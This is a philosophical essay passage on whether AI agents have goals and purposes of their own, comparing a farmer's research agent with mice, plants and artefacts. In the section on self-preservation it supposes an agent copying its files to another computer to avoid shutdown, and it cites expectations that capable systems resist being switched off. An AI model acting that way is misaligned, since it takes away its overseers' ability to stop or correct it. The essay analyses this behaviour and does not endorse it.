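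They criticise a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it chooses the best means to that goal. A mouse in a maze scores high for the goal of reaching cheese if it always takes the best route, and low if it wanders at random. But if there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, and the measure cannot distinguish a mouse that is searching for cheese from one that is wandering. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, random movement is again as good as any other. The measure also assumes that only one agent is making decisions. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

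The missing cheese is less of a problem if we can move the mouse to another maze. It is harder to say exactly what the mouse's goal is, just as it was hard to say whether the fox was after mice, meat or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard think we can always describe a goal in more detail, and that nothing in the behaviour determines which description is right.

Some researchers look for a system's goals inside the system itself, and Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether this works. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. That program did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal that the goal can't be recognised from the weights.

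This shows that we may not be able to read a network's task off its raw weights, at least with programs like theirs. Walsh would expect something similar, because he thinks an amoeba and a cheetah can share a goal without sharing any mechanism. The network may still have learned a definite task, since one could presumably find out which by giving it something to sort. But sorting points into two groups is not much of a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes the more promising approach of testing what an agent can do, then changing its surroundings or giving it several goals at once, and also examining its internal states while it works. If experimenters could find a state that stood for the goal, and redirect the agent by altering that state, they would have the kind of evidence DiFrisco and Gawne ask for in animals.

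Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. But this fit can be objective, as it is between a map and a coastline. They are right that several goals may fit equally well. We can often still narrow them down, though some uncertainty will remain. For example, the farmer could put someone else's finished survey in the agent's folder and see whether the agent uses it or writes its own. This would help show whether the agent was aiming for the farmer to have a survey or only to write one.

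### An agent that revises its goal

Haidemariam makes a much bolder claim, that AI agents show "intrinsic goal dynamics". The paper calls this synthetic teleology and represents it with an equation:

G(t+1) = f(G(t), S(t), Δ, E(t))

Here G(t) is the agent's goal at a given time, S(t) is what it has found out about its situation, Δ is the gap between its intended and actual results, and E(t) stands for constraints such as deadlines and safety rules. The rule f combines these to produce the next goal. In Haidemariam's example, an agent sets out to survey research on AI agents in finance. It finds very few papers, so it changes its goal to a general survey of AI agents with a section on finance. Unlike a thermostat, which changes only what it does to reach its setting, this agent changed the goal itself.

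Haidemariam calls a goal "intrinsic" in the limited sense that it is one of the things the system itself regulates, and does not claim that the system is conscious or keeps itself alive. Some agents probably already have intrinsic goals in this sense.

This does not show that the new goal is the agent's own in the sense that matters to Jonas. If our farmer's agent found almost nothing on lice in one region and widened the survey, it would be doing what a good human assistant would do for an employer. Both the old goal and the new one serve the farmer's wish for useful information. The agent's rule for revising goals also came from training, but this is a weaker objection, since ours came from genes and upbringing. There seems to be no way for one revision to turn out better than another *for the agent*.

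### What keeps the agent going

On the organisational view, the difference would be whether a system's own existence depends on the results of what it does. A mouse has to find food to stay alive. The agent is no worse off if the farmer's survey is useless, because the model's weights stay unchanged in storage during the survey and other people supply the electricity and replace broken chips.

Whether an AI model keeps running depends indirectly on how well it works, because a company will stop running a model that does bad work. But people also keep a knife because it cuts well, and this does not make being kept the knife's goal. An agent that had to earn money to rent its own computers would be closer to a living thing, because it would have to keep acting to stay in existence. It still would not make its own parts, as an oak does when it grows leaves.

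López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, develop a stricter theory along these lines. They complain that if we call something an agent whenever an observer can identify a state it tends towards, we cannot tell norms that a system produces from norms that a user brings to it. They separate four conditions:

- A system is autonomous if it keeps regenerating the constraints it consists of, while taking in matter and energy from outside.
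- It is goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable.
- It is an agent if its own organisation also anticipates what may happen and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings accordingly.
- It is open-ended if it can rebuild the norms and the means of sensing and acting on which its future viability depends.

The research agent does something like anticipating, since it plans its searches before making them. But its plans concern lice treatments rather than its own viability, and it does not regenerate any of its own constraints. It therefore seems to have a version of the third condition without the first two, which organisms had to meet before they could plan anything. López-Díaz and Gershenson present the conditions as open to revision and do not think that intrinsic purpose alone separates every organism from every possible machine. On their theory, a machine could be an agent,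 but its body would have to be very different from a data centre.

An AI agent might still act to preserve itself. Many AI safety researchers expect that a capable system with almost any goal will tend to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal if it isn't running. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains this with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Just as Aristotle's saw has to be hard to cut wood, the farmer's agent has to stay on to finish the survey. The necessity comes from the end somebody imposed. If the farmer's agent copied its files to another computer because the first was about to shut down, it would be preserving itself to finish the survey, whereas on the organisational view a mouse does everything else in order to preserve itself.

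We could look for this difference by watching what the agent does once the survey is done. Fourie's explanation would be a good one if the agent then let itself be shut down, but it would be incomplete if the agent went on protecting itself whatever its task. Fourie allows for such cases, since training, users' requests and the surrounding software may accidentally combine to produce behaviour that no imposed end required. Self-protection of that kind would still not meet the organisational view's standard unless the agent also produced some of what it was protecting.

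### Does an AI system have a nature or a way of life?

Fourie's main conclusion is that people should manage tendencies such as self-preservation as features of advanced AI systems, and not expect to eliminate them. The argument depends on the claim that these systems have only extrinsic ends. Silicon conducts electricity by its own nature, as the wood in a bed burns, but silicon has no tendency to serve users and wood has none to be slept on. People impose those ends through design, training and use, and may impose different ends at different levels. Chips are the material for a computer system, which is the material for a trained model, which is the material for a service that a company sells. A farmer using the service wants accurate information, while the company may want him to use it as often as possible.

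This account describes AI systems well if they are only artefacts. But a synthetic cell would be made by people and still have ends of its own, so Fourie cannot infer that an AI system's ends are extrinsic just from the fact that people made it. The inference also needs the premise that the system has no inner source of ends, but Fourie grants that such systems can have complex internal dynamics and even modify themselves.

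A sheepdog puppy eats, plays and runs away from things before anyone trains it, and training redirects some of that behavior. A typical neural network has random weights before training, so it pursues nothing that training could redirect. Holt argued that a fungus can divert an ant to the fungus's ends only because the ant already has ends of its own. By that standard, training gives a network the only purposes it has, rather than diverting earlier ones.

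Under Walsh's account, the research agent seems at first to have a stronger claim to purposes of its own. It can do a range of things, and when one database goes offline, it treats another that still works as an opportunity. It can also put one part of its task aside for another, which a torpedo cannot do. Yet everything it does that day is part of carrying out the farmer's request. Nahas would ask what way of life that request belongs to. A sheepdog that has finished work goes off to eat or sleep, but once the agent has delivered its report, it does nothing until the next request.

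For Nahas, then, the answer depends on whether the agent has a life of its own in which its tasks have a place. Present agents do not, but that could change. A company might give an agent a very general mission, such as looking after a nature reserve, and leave it to set its own tasks for years. Foot could reply that the agent still belongs to no life form, so there is no standard for how things of its kind live. Nahas, who thinks that each goat works out its own way of being a goat, would find it harder to rule the agent out.

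### Basl and Sandler on the good of artefacts

So far, the main difference between the agent and a mouse has been that the mouse benefits from reaching its goals. Two environmental philosophers, John Basl and Ronald Sandler, doubt that we can draw this line. In Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, the starting point is plants, which most people think acid rain can harm even though plants feel nothing. The argument goes as follows:

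1. A plant's parts exist because of what similar parts did for its ancestors. Flowers produce nectar, for example, because nectar attracted pollinators.
2. Anything whose parts exist because of such selection is directed towards ends.
3. Anything directed towards ends has a good of its own, which consists in whatever helps it to reach them.
4. Therefore, plants have a good of their own.

But people also select the parts of artefacts for what those parts do. Cars have wheels because wheels help them move, so by the same reasoning a car would have a good of its own.

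Basl and Sandler look for a difference between plants and cars that would explain why plants have purposes of their own and cars do not. They argue that it is not enough to say plants are alive, because that does not explain why being alive matters. Nor is it enough that living things respond to changes and repair themselves, since computers also speed up their fans when they get hot and isolate damaged files. Natural origin cannot be the difference either, because running out of nutrients would be bad even for a synthetic cell.

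Basl and Sandler argue that an artefact's ends can be its own even if they came from its designer. They give the example of a girl whose parents have arranged her genes and upbringing so that she will want to be a musician. Her parents' intentions explain her ambition, but the ambition is hers. It also doesn't matter that people made the artefact to use it, since a broken leg is bad for a dog even if breeders produced the dog to catch rats. Basl and Sandler find no difference that would exclude artefacts, so they accept that artefacts have a good of their own. They suggest that if humans died out, rusting would still be bad for the cars we left behind.

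If they are right, their argument applies easily to our research agent. Training and design selected its parts for completing tasks, so a power cut that interrupted the survey would be bad for the agent as well as for the farmer.

Most philosophers have taken the conclusion about cars as a sign that the argument is flawed. Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, points out that people who say washing a chef's knife by hand is good for it typically mean that this helps the knife work well, not that it benefits the knife. Gary Varner tried to exclude artefacts by holding that only natural selection can give things a good of their own. Moosavi replies that Varner never explained why the kind of selection should matter. Varner's proposal would also deny a good to synthetic cells, and might grant one to the crystals that form clay, since these may undergo natural selection.

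Moosavi thinks the mistake begins with trying to reduce functions to something else, such as a history of selection. She argues that a non-reductive account can support the claim that plants have a good of their own without extending it to machines, though she admits that this argument is more limited. Foot's account seems to be roughly of this kind, because it starts from how a sort of living thing lives. But someone who doubts that plants have a good of their own will probably also doubt an account that starts by describing their lives in terms of ends.

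One can also reject the third step directly. Genes that disrupt sperm production in their own favour have a selected effect, but that effect need not be good for anything larger than the gene. According to Moosavi, Basl's later version of the argument avoids this problem by counting only selection among whole organisms. That helps with the genes, but it does not explain why being directed towards an end should make reaching it good *for* the thing directed.

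The organisational view has an explanation, and Basl and Sandler may dismiss it too quickly. They treat metabolism as part of the definition of life, so appealing to it would beg the question. But Jonas thought metabolism mattered because an organism exists only as long as its activity succeeds, not simply because living things have it. A computer that cools itself comes a little closer to this than a car does, since it may break down if the fan stops, but it does not make the fan or the processor. An iron pan left in water will eventually rust away, so it too can cease to exist, but not because anything it was doing has failed. This seems to me a real difference between a maple and a pan, though someone could still deny that either has a good of its own.

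Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, calls it a "central dogma of environmental ethics" that organisms differ fundamentally from artefacts in having interests that deserve moral consideration. He thinks synthetic organisms force us to re-examine this dogma because they are both organisms and artefacts.

### Purpose and consciousness

Peter Singer holds that only beings that can feel have interests. Basl and Sandler reply by distinguishing *having* an interest in something from *taking* an interest in it. A maple cannot take an interest in sunlight, because that would require awareness, but sunlight may still be in its interest.

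Whether the research agent has purposes of its own is therefore a different question from whether it is conscious. If a system could suffer, its suffering would presumably be bad for it even if it produced none of its own parts and had no way of life. A synthetic bacterium could have ends of its own without feeling anything when it failed to reach them. If an agent writes "I want to finish this survey", that doesn't settle either question, because it learned to write such sentences from text by people who do want things.

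Basl and Sandler say that a thing must have a good of its own to deserve moral consideration, but that having one is not enough. Someone could therefore agree with them that rust is bad for a car and still think we have no duty to the car to prevent it.
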